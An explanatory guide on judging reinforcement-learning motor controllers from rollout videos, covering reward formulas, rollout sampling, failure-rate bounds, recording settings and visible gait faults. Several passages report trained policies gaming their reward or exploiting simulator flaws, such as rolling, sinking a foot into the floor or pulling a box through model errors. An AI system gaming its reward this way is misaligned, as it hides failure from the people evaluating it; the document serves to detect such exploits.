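# Watching rollout videos to judge learned motor behavior

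## What a rollout video is and what people use it for

A rollout video is a recording of a robot or a simulated body, such as a humanoid, four-legged machine or animated character, moving under a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high scores become more frequent. People who train controllers watch rollout videos to see what the training produced, and they publish the videos with their papers as evidence that it worked. How much a viewer can conclude from a video depends on the claim being judged.

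### The basic terms

Walker2D, a standard practice problem, can illustrate all of them. It comes with Gymnasium, an open-source library of test problems for reinforcement learning. The body has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, connected by six hinges. It moves in only two dimensions, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways, and its task is to travel to the right.

The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the body senses into motor commands. Here it takes in 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the six joint angles, and nine speeds) and outputs six torques, one for each joint. The simulator computes the motion in *physics steps* of 0.002 seconds. The policy holds each command for four physics steps, so the *control step*, the interval between two commands, lasts 0.008 seconds. Current work on humanoids uses similar intervals. *GaitSpan* (2026),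 a paper on training a humanoid to walk and then run, uses a physics step of 0.005 seconds and a control step of 0.02 seconds.

A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting state until the episode ends, also called a "trajectory" or "episode" (OpenAI, *Part 1*). A Walker2D rollout starts with the body upright, apart from a small random disturbance, and lasts up to 1,000 control steps, or eight seconds. It ends early if the torso leaves a permitted range of heights or tilts by more than one radian, about 57 degrees. The *return* is the total reward collected in one rollout.

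Training also depends on chance. The *training seed* is the number that starts the random number generator for a training run, and changing it can produce a different gait, even with the same method. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) reports significant variation across seeds for a humanoid with all other settings fixed. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), some of the 100 seeds produced a humanoid that hopped on one leg. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved at one moment of training. A video of a single rollout therefore shows only one run of one checkpoint from one training seed.

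### Why the return leaves the movement open

On each control step Walker2D pays a bonus of 1 for staying within the limits on height and tilt, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small charge for large commands:

reward = 1 + speed − 0.001 × (sum of the six squared commands)

The speed on each step is the distance covered in that step divided by 0.008 seconds. Over a rollout, these speeds add up to the distance between the start and the finish divided by 0.008, regardless of what happened in between. The penalty for commands has little effect because each command lies between −1 and 1, which limits the penalty to at most 6 points in a whole rollout.

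If the trainer widened the limits on height and tilt until they excluded nothing, two very different policies could earn the same return. One might walk upright while the other tucked in its legs and rolled along the floor like a hoop. If both covered 16 metres in the eight seconds, an average of 2 metres per second, and both lost 2 points for their commands, each return would be 1,000 + 2,000 − 2 = 2,998, and nobody could tell from that number which policy had walked.

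The rolling body would fail under the default limits during its first somersault, but only because someone foresaw rolling and wrote a rule against it. A walker that keeps its torso upright while dragging one leg behind it breaks neither limit.

A simulated robot can earn a high return by standing still. *Simple random search* points out that the Humanoid, a three-dimensional relative of Walker2D, receives a bonus of 5 for every step it stays upright, so a Humanoid that stands motionless for 1,000 steps collects nearly 5,000. Earlier researchers had used a return of 2,500 as the target for learning methods.

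Splitting the return into its parts helps with some of this. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a guide that accompanies the TorchRL software library, recommends checking whether the agent favors a single component of the reward. That check would expose the motionless Humanoid, whose speed term is close to zero, but it would not distinguish the walker from the hoop, because their terms are identical. Somebody has to look at the body, or at least at a record of its joints, to tell those two apart.

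### Debugging, publishing and reviewing

The same PyTorch guide lists the question "Have you visualized your agents?" near the top, because a picture can reveal things that learning curves (graphs of return against training time) will not, such as a bug or an exploit, which is a behavior that collects reward through a loophole in the reward or the simulator. Gymnasium's *Recording Agents* goes further and says that a ten-second video sometimes reveals problems that people miss after hours of looking at reward plots. Neither page offers a measurement, but the practical advice hardly needs one, because the hoop's learning curve could climb to 2,998 exactly as the walker's does.

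When debugging, a trainer can tell from one clip of a rolling body that something went wrong, and if unsure can run the policy again, move the camera or print out the forces. Some groups now hand part of the viewing to an AI model. In *ROOT* (2026), a model watches the rollout from the supplied camera views, describes falls, progress, torso and legs, and then gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as limb coordination. It also receives the simulator's data on early termination and torso flips, and its description of any fall must agree with that data, evidently because the designers did not want to rely on the video alone to determine whether the body fell.

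Videos also support claims in papers. In its 2026 *instruction for authors*, the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) "highly encouraged" authors to submit a video and suggested a maximum of three minutes. When a claim is about how a movement looks, the clip is direct evidence. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), by researchers who trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movement, shows their running character beside one from an earlier method and calls their own motion significantly more natural. Readers can compare the two and disagree. Other researchers score the videos they watch. For *Reinforcement Learning from Wild Animal Videos* (2024), they rendered a rollout of each policy for a four-legged robot and graded it by hand: 1 if the movement was perfectly identifiable as the intended skill, 0.5 if it was close, and 0 if it was unrecognizable or ambiguous. These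 grades are still the opinions of people who knew which skill they hoped to see.

Judging another group's claim is harder, because the reader usually has little besides the clip and cannot try another seed, load an earlier checkpoint or see the takes the authors left out. CoRL's *instruction for reviewers* tells them to weigh whether experiments or analysis objectively establish the claims, and to be "appropriately skeptical of strong real-world claims supported only by simulation". It treats evaluation on real hardware as the strongest evidence a reviewer can ask for. That advice addresses the difference between simulation and the real world, but not the risk that one good rollout is unrepresentative, which exists on real hardware too.

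### Naturalness, physical plausibility and competence

"It looks right" can mean at least three things. *Naturalness* is how closely viewers think a movement resembles that of a real person or animal. *Physical plausibility* is whether a real body, with real limits on force and contact, could make the movement. *Competence* is whether the policy does the intended task reliably under the intended conditions.

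Any one of these can occur without the other two. Suppose the task is to cover 16 metres in eight seconds in the simulator by any means, and the engineers hope to build the body later.

- **Natural only.** The body strolls with an easy, human-looking step. Its hips need five times the torque that any suitable motor can deliver, and in most rollouts it falls before the halfway mark.
- **Plausible only.** The body shuffles forward on its knees in small jerks and covers 2 metres. Every force is within the limits of a real machine, but the movement resembles no animal and the task fails.
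- **Competent only.** The body rolls the full distance in every one of several hundred rollouts. It gets its push by sinking a foot into the floor and letting the simulator throw it out again.

The last case depends on how the engineers worded the task. If they had asked for walking, or for a controller that also works on the finished machine, the rolling policy would not be competent.

In real data, too, how natural a motion looks to people is a weak guide to whether a body could perform it. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PP-Motion*, took thousands of computer-generated human motions and trained a controller in a physics simulator to follow each one as closely as the simulated physics allowed. They measured physical error as the remaining distance between the controller's motion and the original. They then tested MotionCritic, an older scoring program trained only on people's choices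 of the best or worst motion in a group of four. MotionCritic agreed with the human verdict on 85% of pairs in the main test set, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with the physical scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On a second set the figures were 68% and 0.15. A program trained on both kinds of label reached 85% and 0.73 on the main set, so naturalness and physical plausibility are compatible.

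The physical score can also be wrong, because a controller that learned badly will make a feasible motion look infeasible. A simulator can also allow unrealistic motion. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations*, Wang, Bianco and colleagues (2026) trained a muscle-driven model of a sprinter and found that a contact point under the heel, inherited from an earlier model, gave unrealistically high leverage and friction. They raised the contact point and reduced its friction, which discouraged policies from landing on the heel to exploit that leverage. They also warn that motion that looks plausible isn't guaranteed to have the biomechanical accuracy that medicine and sports science require.

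Some studies now ask viewers the three questions separately. In *Long-Term Composition of Human-Object Interactions* (2026), 25 volunteers compared pairs of clips and chose which one followed the task list better, which showed more humanlike movement, and which was more physically plausible. These questions nearly match the distinction drawn here, but following the task list in one clip shows a single success, not competence, and viewers can mark down only visible physical faults, such as a sliding foot or a hand inside an object.

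### "Can happen" and "usually happens"

People use the same clip to support two different claims. One is that a behavior *can happen*, meaning that the policy did it at least once. An uncut, unaltered clip is enough to establish that. The other is that the behavior *usually happens*, which no number of good clips can establish without an *attempt count*, the number of rollouts or takes from which somebody chose the clips. A walker that succeeds in one rollout out of twenty will yield about three good clips in sixty tries, and they will look just like three good clips from a walker that succeeds nineteen times out of twenty.

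Viewers tend to infer more from a rollout video than it shows. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that when an AI system performs a task, people immediately estimate its general competence in related areas, and that their estimate is usually far too high. In his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) estimated that it takes ten years or more to get from a laboratory demonstration to a robot that works 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine of reliability. He based this rule of thumb on his long career founding robot companies rather than on measurements.

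If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest failure rate that is still plausible after n successes and no failures. For large n, this is roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the rate as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. For a clip of one success, the formula gives 95%, even if the clip shows the only attempt anyone made. A three-minute video can fit 22 complete Walker2D rollouts. If all of them succeed and no attempts were left out, a failure rate of nearly 13% is still possible. Supporting Brooks's 99.9% would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

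A success rate can be uncertain even when every trial is counted. The humanoid in *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows* (2026) completed all 20 of its physical trials of a catwalk gait, about 23 steps each, without falling. That is far better evidence than a clip, but it is still consistent with a fall rate as high as one in every seven or eight walks. The formula behind that estimate also assumes independent trials, and *Physical AI* notes that trials on one robot may share a setup, an operator or a continuous stretch of operation. When some trials fail, the counts need to be larger than most people expect. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, says it takes about 100 real rollouts to measure a single success rate with a margin of ten percentage points either way.

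To count successes, someone also has to write down what success means before watching. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe an episode in which a robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated over the table for a few seconds, put the cup down and tipped it over. Of the three authors who watched it, two called it a failure and one called it a success.

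A claim that a policy "usually" succeeds applies only to the conditions in which its attempts were counted. In the same paper, one policy for folding a shirt succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganized, the policy failed all eight further attempts from the same arrangements.

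## Choosing which rollouts to record, and how

Any of the choices behind a rollout video can hide a fault: the training run, the checkpoint, the body's starting position, the length of the recording, the camera position and the frame rate. Someone chooses each of these, or leaves it at its default, before anyone watches the video.

### Training seeds and checkpoints

The *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* guide for Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, advises several training runs because the training seed alone can change the result. Filming only the run with the highest return hides how often the method produces something worse. Even several runs can miss a common outcome. If one training run in five ends in a one-legged hop, there is about an even chance that none of three runs will show it (0.8³ = 0.51). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes at least three training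 seeds when authors report the resources used in training, and asks them to state that three seeds give a range, not a confidence interval.

Programmers also use "seed" for the number that sets the starting state of an episode. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how robot policies encode their movements, keeps these rollout seeds separate from training seeds. A hundred clips from one checkpoint still show a single policy, even if each clip has a different rollout seed.

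The choice of checkpoint matters because, as Stable-Baselines3 notes, performance can drop sharply in the middle of training. Keeping the best checkpoint is fine, since that is the policy people will use. But if a trainer picks it because its rollouts looked good, publishing those same rollouts is misleading. They looked good partly by luck, so new ones will tend to look worse. Recording new rollouts after choosing the checkpoint solves this. *Beyond Reconstruction* picks its checkpoint by how accurately the policy predicts actions in validation data, which requires no rollouts.

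### Starting states

The standard test bodies in Gymnasium start each episode in nearly the same pose. *Hopper*, a one-legged body similar to Walker2D, varies each starting position by at most 0.005, or about 0.3 degrees for a joint angle in radians. The limit is 0.01 in *Humanoid* and 0.1, or almost 6 degrees, in *Half Cheetah*, a flat two-legged runner. Ten Hopper clips therefore test the policy from almost the same pose, and a hopper that cannot recover from a five-degree lean could look flawless in all of them. The trainer can widen the range by changing one setting.

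Harder starting conditions can hide faults too. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a large Toyota Research Institute (TRI) test of robot arms trained on human demonstrations, describes an example. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, one policy succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 rollouts, and in 89 of them the robot never left its initial pose before time ran out. The freezing did not appear when the team deliberately moved the conditions away from those in training, so a video made only under the harder conditions would have missed it.

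On a real robot, somebody has to rebuild each starting state by hand. The TRI team gave its operators a picture of the desired scene laid over the live camera image, and the operators moved the objects until the two matched. They ran every policy once from that arrangement, in random order and without knowing which policy was running, before setting up the next arrangement. Changes in lighting during the day then affect all the policies about equally.

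### Which episodes the recorder saves

By default, Gymnasium records episodes whose number is a perfect cube below 1,000, and every thousandth episode after that. Its documentation also lists episode 4, but the code skips it. The code rounds the cube root of the episode number to the nearest whole number, cubes that, and records the episode only if the result matches its number. For episode 4, the cube root is about 1.6, which rounds to 2, and 2 cubed is 8.

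With episodes numbered from zero, the cubes below 1,000 are 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512 and 729, which gives ten clips. Every thousandth episode from 1,000 to 9,000 adds nine more, so a trainer gets 19 clips from the first 10,000 episodes. More than half come from the first 730, when the body is probably still falling over. Because the policy keeps changing, each clip shows at most one attempt by a given version. A trainer can use the clips to see when a gait appeared or went wrong, but not to establish how often any one version works.

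Gymnasium recommends recording periodically during training and recording every episode when evaluating a finished policy. Its training example saves every 250th episode, which gives 40 clips from 10,000 episodes. It also suggests triggers that start the recorder when an episode is interesting. These are useful for finding bugs, but their clips are not a fair sample. To estimate how often something happens, the trainer has to decide before the rollouts begin either to record all of them or to record episodes whose numbers are drawn at random.

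Gymnasium's evaluation example records four episodes of CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, under a policy that picks actions at random. Its sample output shows a 100% success rate because the example counts any return above zero as a success. The printed returns equal the number of steps each episode lasted, so even the shortest episode, at 15 steps, counts as a success.

### Exploration noise

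Most learning algorithms add random variation to the commands during training so that the body tries new movements. A video recorded during training includes this noise, so a tremor in the clip may come from the noise alone. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation recommends evaluating in a separate copy of the environment. For policies that choose commands partly at random, it also suggests the deterministic setting, which always gives the same command in the same situation and often performs better.

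The deterministic setting can make a policy look better than it will perform for users who leave the randomness on. If the simulator is also deterministic and the starting state never changes, every rollout is the same, so fifty clips contain no more information than one. A caption should state which setting the clip used.

### Clip length

Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, has three recording flags, which its page *Recording video clips during training* describes. `--video` turns recording on, `--video_length` sets the length of each clip, and `--video_interval` sets how often a new clip starts. Both settings are in control steps, not seconds or episodes. The example on that page records 100 steps out of every 500, and another Isaac Lab example records 200 out of every 1,500. At the 0.02-second control step used for the humanoid in *GaitSpan*, those clips would last two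 and four seconds. Recording slows training, which is a reason people keep clips short and infrequent.

Scheduling clips by step count can leave the same parts of every episode unfilmed. Half Cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps. With one simulation running, 100-step clips recorded every 500 steps would always start at step 0 or step 500, so steps 100 to 499 and 600 to 999 would never be filmed, however long training lasted. An interval that does not divide evenly into the episode length, such as 530, shifts the starting point each time.

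When many simulated bodies train in parallel, they fall and restart at different times, so no single moment is the natural end of a clip. In that case, the recorder in ManiSkill, a library of simulated robot tasks, cuts the video after a fixed number of steps (*Recording Episodes*). A clip may therefore start just after a stumble or end just before a fall.

Stopping early can hide a success as well. On a task where a robot turns a mug right side up, the TRI team measured a higher success rate on the real robot than in simulation, across all policies. An operator decided when to stop the real rollouts, while the simulator ended each rollout at a time limit even if the robot had nearly finished. When the team cut off the real rollouts at the simulator's limit, the real robot's success rate fell to a similarly low level.

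### Camera

Isaac Lab places its default camera 7.5 metres from the origin along each of the three axes, about 13 metres away in a straight line, and records a picture 1,280 pixels wide. With a 60-degree horizontal field of view, the picture covers about 15 metres at that distance, or 85 pixels per metre, so a foot that slides two centimetres moves less than two pixels. From 3 metres away with the same lens, it would move about seven. Individual tasks can override the default, and should do so when the video will be used to judge foot contact.

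A body that walks away leaves a fixed camera's view, so the standard Gymnasium bodies use a camera that follows them. Hopper's camera stays 3 metres away and looks slightly down. But a following camera keeps the body in the middle of the picture, so the viewer can judge its progress only by the floor moving past. On a plain floor, a body running on the spot looks much like one covering ground. In a single side view, one leg can also hide the other.

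When several simulations run in parallel, the recorder in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.utils.wrappers.record* tiles their images into one frame. The video then shows all of the rollouts instead of a hand-picked best one, though each gets fewer pixels when the video is scaled to fit a screen. By default, the recorder also saves the simulation state at each control step, so the scene can be rendered again later from another angle. According to the documentation, these states may not be enough to reproduce the rollout.

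### Frames and physics steps

A video at 30 frames a second has one frame every 33.3 milliseconds. MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Walker2D, computes the body's motion every 2 milliseconds, so 16 or 17 physics steps pass between frames. A contact force that lasts three steps, or 6 milliseconds, has only an 18% chance of coinciding with a frame. Most such forces therefore fall between frames, though their effect on the body may be visible afterwards.

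The length of a control step varies between bodies, even in the same simulator. The last column of this table applies to videos that have one image per control step and play at 30 images a second.

| Body | Physics step | Control step | Physics steps per frame in a real-time video at 30 frames a second | Playback speed with one image per control step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, Hopper | 2 ms | 4 × 2 = 8 ms | 16.7 | 4.2 times slower than real time |
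| Humanoid | 3 ms | 5 × 3 = 15 ms | 11.1 | 2.2 times slower |
| Half Cheetah | 10 ms | 5 × 10 = 50 ms | 3.3 | 1.5 times faster |

The Humanoid page gives the physics step as 0.001 seconds in its text but 0.003 in the calculation beside it. Only 0.003 matches the stated control step of 0.015 seconds. Default steps also differ between simulators. RoboVerse, a platform that runs robot tasks in several simulators, lists 1/500 second for MuJoCo, 1/240 for PyBullet, 1/100 for SAPIEN and 1/60 for Isaac Sim. With these defaults, each frame of a real-time video at 30 frames a second covers between 2 and about 17 physics steps.

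The playback speeds in the table can mislead anyone judging naturalness, because what viewers notice depends on speed. ManiSkill saves one image per control step and by default plays 30 images a second, however long the control step is. If a recorder with those settings filmed Walker2D, an eight-second rollout would become a 33-second video, and a jerky walk might look smooth. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, recommends control steps between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. With 0.1-second steps, the same settings would play the movement at three times its real speed. Gymnasium's code example takes the frame rate from the environment's own settings instead of using a fixed number.

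ManiSkill can also save an image after every physics step with the `render_substeps` option, which is off by default because it runs more slowly. With 2-millisecond steps, it would produce 500 images per simulated second, so eight seconds of walking would take over two minutes to watch at 30 frames a second. That is too long for routine viewing, but the option is useful for examining a short stretch in which a foot seems to pass through the floor.

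### How many rollouts without a failure

The bound for n successes and no failures, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also tells a trainer how many clips to record. Here p is the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, and for ten clean rollouts it is 26%. A policy that fails about a quarter of the time would still produce ten clean clips in a row one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a policy that fails more often would do so less often than that. Fifty clean rollouts bring the limit down to 5.8%. Solving for n instead gives the number of rollouts needed to reach a chosen limit:

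n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the trainer needs 299 rollouts without a failure. The formula no longer applies if any rollout fails. One failure in 50 rollouts raises the upper limit from 5.8% to about 9.1%.

"Failure" here means any fault that a viewer can mark as present or absent. Common faults show up within a few clips. The robot froze in 44.5% of rollouts in the TRI test, so someone who watched five at random would have had only a 5% chance of missing the fault. A viewer would need to watch 29 clips to catch a fault that occurs in one rollout out of ten with the same confidence.

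The calculation is valid only under three assumptions, and ordinary recording habits violate all of them. First, the rollouts must all come from one fixed policy, so clips from different points in training can't be added together. Second, they must be drawn at random from the conditions the claim is about. Fifty Hopper episodes without a failure from the default start therefore can't be used to bound the failure rate after a push. Third, the rollouts must be independent, so repeating a deterministic rollout from the same state adds no information.

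Rollouts from several training seeds need separate counts for each seed. Suppose a trainer makes five policies from five seeds and records ten rollouts of each without a failure. The 50 successes limit the average failure rate of the five policies to 5.8%. But each policy has passed only ten tests, so any one of them could still have a failure rate of 26%. Someone who reuses the method will train with a new seed, so the relevant sample is the five training runs. Five good runs out of five are consistent with a method that fails in up to 45% of runs.

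### How many rollouts robot researchers run

Most published trial counts are small. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their control methods, finds that papers typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition and no confidence interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, published a month earlier, reviewed 113 papers, of which only 70 gave a trial count. Of the 89 papers that used a real robot, 19 did not report how many times they ran it. Among the 39 papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common count was 10 and the median was 15.

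The TRI team ran 50 rollouts on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition. The evaluation guidelines of Kress-Gazit and colleagues set no minimum number of trials, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the TRI team chose its numbers "by fiat rather than derivation". The zero-failure bound gives a rough idea of what conclusions these counts could support if every rollout succeeded.

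| Rollouts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Where this count occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | Gymnasium's evaluation example |
| 10 | 26% | Most common count in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* |
| 15 | 18% | Median count in the same survey |
| 50 | 5.8% | TRI team, hardware |
| 200 | 1.5% | TRI team, simulation |
| 300 | 1.0% | *Beyond Reconstruction*, per task in one simulated benchmark |

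The comparison is a little unfair to the TRI team, which wanted to know which of several policies was better and deliberately made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%. Uncertainty is greatest near 50%, at about 14 percentage points either way for 50 rollouts and 7 for 200. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, runs 10 episodes per task and reports a margin of about 30 points. It treats its single-task results as coarse indicators and recommends at least 100 episodes for drawing conclusions from one task.

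Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. Matched starting states reduce the number needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 matched pairs can separate two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points, assuming the policies get different results on 30% of the pairs. The literature does not report that figure.

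The method of calculating the interval matters most when no rollout has failed. *Beyond Reconstruction* uses a bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws outcomes from the recorded ones and measures how much the success rate varies. If every recorded outcome is a success, every redraw is too, so the calculated uncertainty is zero. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), another robot-learning paper, starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely, as the TRI team does, and updates that assumption with the results. After ten clean rollouts, this approach gives an upper limit of 24% on the failure rate, close to the 26% from the simple formula. Kress-Gazit and colleagues urge authors to print the counts as well as the percentage. Readers need counts such as "15 of 18" to calculate an interval themselves, because "83.3%" doesn't show how many rollouts were run.

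None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. The TRI team states this limit for its own intervals, which apply to individual checkpoints. The intervals also don't carry over from simulation to hardware. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 attempts at the same task on the real arm.

Hardware trials are slow, which explains much of the shortfall there. At a minute per trial, 299 rollouts take about five hours for one policy on one task, before any repairs. Time doesn't justify a shortfall in simulation. The video from 299 full Walker2D rollouts would run for about 40 minutes, and nobody has to watch all of it. A program can log the distance, duration and falls for every rollout, and a person can then watch all the failures and a random sample of the rest.

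## Reading a clip: faults in a gait that can be seen

A viewer can read a clip by playing it five times and looking at one thing each time: the overall strategy, the trunk, the two sides of the body, the feet, and the last second. The strategy comes first because footwork matters little if the body travels on its back. Most visible faults have several possible causes, and the video rarely shows which one is responsible. It helps to have the reward formula and the rules for ending an episode at hand, but the viewer usually needs a further check.

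### The whole strategy

On the first pass, the viewer tries to describe in one sentence how the body gets from start to finish. For the Half Cheetah in a video from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), that sentence would be "it moves along on its back". The reward was for forward speed, not posture, and Half Cheetah has no rule that ends an episode when the body turns over.

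Irpan gives a best guess at how training produced this behavior. During early random movements, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the body learned to fall forward every time. It then learned that one large burst of force produced a backflip, which earned a little more. Once the body landed on its back in every episode, learning to move in that position was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

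Irpan calls this a poor local optimum, a strategy that small changes cannot improve even though a very different one would earn more. He does not count it as reward hacking, in which a strategy earns more than the intended one. Comparing the return with that of an upright runner from another training seed can help tell the two apart. If the upright runner earns more, the reward already favors running upright and this training run got stuck. If the upside-down body earns more, the trainer has to change the reward, the rules or the simulated body.

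Missing or badly set termination rules produce many of these strategies. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a first-hand account from researchers who wanted as many different humanoid gaits as possible. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that values near zero were impossible. Then they removed the rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, while its feet hardly touched the ground. In *Realistic Physics Based Character Controller*, Booth and Ivanov (2020) ended episodes when the reward fell below a threshold, and found that the right threshold was crucial to keep a character from running on its knees. In the Robohub article, a character learning a backflip without early termination fell down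 and mimed the flip on the ground.

A body that stands still, like the motionless Humanoid, usually points to the survival bonus, the reward for not having fallen. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a version of Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. With a bonus of 5 it balanced but never stepped forward, and with no bonus it struggled to find even a basic gait. They link falling forward to a bonus that is too small. In *Accelerate Reinforcement Learning with PID Controllers in the Pendulum Simulations* (2022), a Hopper that apparently did nothing until time ran out averaged 989 points, compared with 581 for a conventional feedback controller.

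The first pass can also reveal simulator faults, especially when a robot handles objects. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), researchers trained a humanoid inside a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what happens next. In one rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the box slid towards a distant hand as if pulled. Exploiting these errors raised the reward. The researchers then ran the same policies on the real robot, where the errors could not occur, and used the recordings to correct the simulator.

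Other simulator faults look physically possible. A humanoid in *ResMimic* (2025) learned to lift a box with only its wrists and hands. This could work in the training simulator but failed in a second simulator and on the real robot. After the researchers added a reward for the contacts a human demonstrator had used, the humanoid also pressed the box against its torso and arms, and the skill transferred better. If a grip looks precarious, running the policy in a second simulator is an easy next check.

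### The trunk and arms

On the second pass, the viewer looks for a trunk that leans, twists or pitches, and for any joint that seems frozen. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose waist stayed twisted at its 45-degree limit on every step. Bora had removed the penalty on waist movement because the reward settings came from a robot that turns with its hips. With no reward term for the waist, small side effects of the other terms pushed it in one direction until it reached the limit.

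Mean reward and fall rate did not reveal the twist. The twisted policy had a higher mean reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%). Bora's evidence is the logged joint angle, not a video, but a 45-degree twist should be obvious to anyone who looks at the trunk. A plot of each joint's angle against its limits shows whether other joints are stuck too.

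Thrashing arms have less obvious causes. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used the same reward to train a humanoid with two learning algorithms. The established algorithm, PPO, produced a natural walk, while their own algorithm produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. Earlier researchers had tuned the reward for PPO. Stronger penalties smoothed the new algorithm's gait but made PPO's too slow to be useful.

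The 2018 Robohub article lists jitter, excessive limb movement and asymmetric gaits among the common faults of characters trained by reinforcement learning. It attributes them to crude body models, which let characters exploit quirks of the simulation. The first check is to record a deterministic rollout, which rules out exploration noise. If the thrashing remains, the penalties may be too weak or the joints too strong. Reda and colleagues describe an experiment that scaled a body's torque limits between 0.6 and 1.6 times the default. Higher limits brought higher returns, although they also tend to produce unnatural movement. Limits that were too low stopped the body from learning to walk. Reda and colleagues suggest starting training with high limits and lowering them gradually.

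Good trunk posture should not make up for faults in the legs. *PhySA* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, uses an AI model to score how good the movement looks. The model already tended to give higher scores to movement with more jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), which was a reason to suspect that appearances could mislead it. To test this, the researchers trained a policy to keep its torso upright and swing its arms symmetrically, with nothing to limit jerk in the lower body. This evidence concerns an AI scorer, not people, but it is one reason to judge the trunk and the feet on separate passes.

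### Left and right

Few gaits are symmetrical at any single instant, so the viewer has to compare the two halves of a stride. The four-legged robot that Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) walks by putting its feet down in the order right front, left rear, left front, right rear, so the second half of the stride mirrors the first. In a limp, the halves differ because one leg takes longer steps, drags, or only props up the body while the other pushes it forward.

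The task can cause a limp. Sripada and Warrier (2025), in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, built a small robot from four slab-like legs, modelled on TARS from the film *Interstellar*. In simulation, one of its policies kept one side of the body mostly upright while the other side swung back and forth. This happened when the robot did not start out facing its target, so the uneven gait may have been a way of turning. Moving the target to the opposite side would test this. If the limp changes sides, the robot is steering, and if it stays on the same side, the policy has a bias.

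Comparing policies trained with different seeds can help explain a limp. When the body, the reward and the task are all left-right symmetric, the side of the limp is a matter of chance, so different seeds should produce limps on both sides. A limp that affects the same leg across seeds suggests a mistake in the body model or the scene.

Tests can also create a false asymmetry. Bora reset many simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them all at once, so every robot was at the same point in its stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of them, but a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. When the pushes came at random times within a one-second window, stronger pushes caused more falls and the difference between left and right disappeared. A viewer who sees a robot repeatedly fall to the left should vary the timing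 of the push before concluding that a leg is at fault.

### Feet and ground

The fourth pass needs a close camera. The viewer looks for feet that tap, drag or never leave the floor, and for footskate, the sliding of a foot that should be planted.

Rapid foot tapping often means that the reward penalizes energy use too little. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty from their reward, every policy tapped its feet at high frequency, and one fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. They warn that such movements can burn out a real robot's motors and do not transfer to hardware. It makes sense to measure energy used per metre travelled next.

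A viewer who sees footskate can check whether the reward penalizes it. The reward in *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) penalizes the horizontal speed of any foot touching the ground. It also penalizes stumbling, defined as a horizontal force on a foot more than five times the vertical force. Ordinary friction rarely allows a horizontal force much greater than the vertical one, so a ratio that high suggests the foot has caught on an edge. If a foot slides despite a penalty, the friction settings and the contact points on the sole are the next things to check.

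Logs can fail to show that a robot's feet never leave the floor. Bora trained the humanoid to lift one leg by following a target motion, and a program raised the height of the lift whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The logged error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the program raised the height at all seven checks. But the hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 59 degrees (about 1.03 radians), and both feet stayed on the ground. Averaging hid the failure, because if one joint out of ten is off by 1.03 radians for 30% of the motion, it adds only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average.

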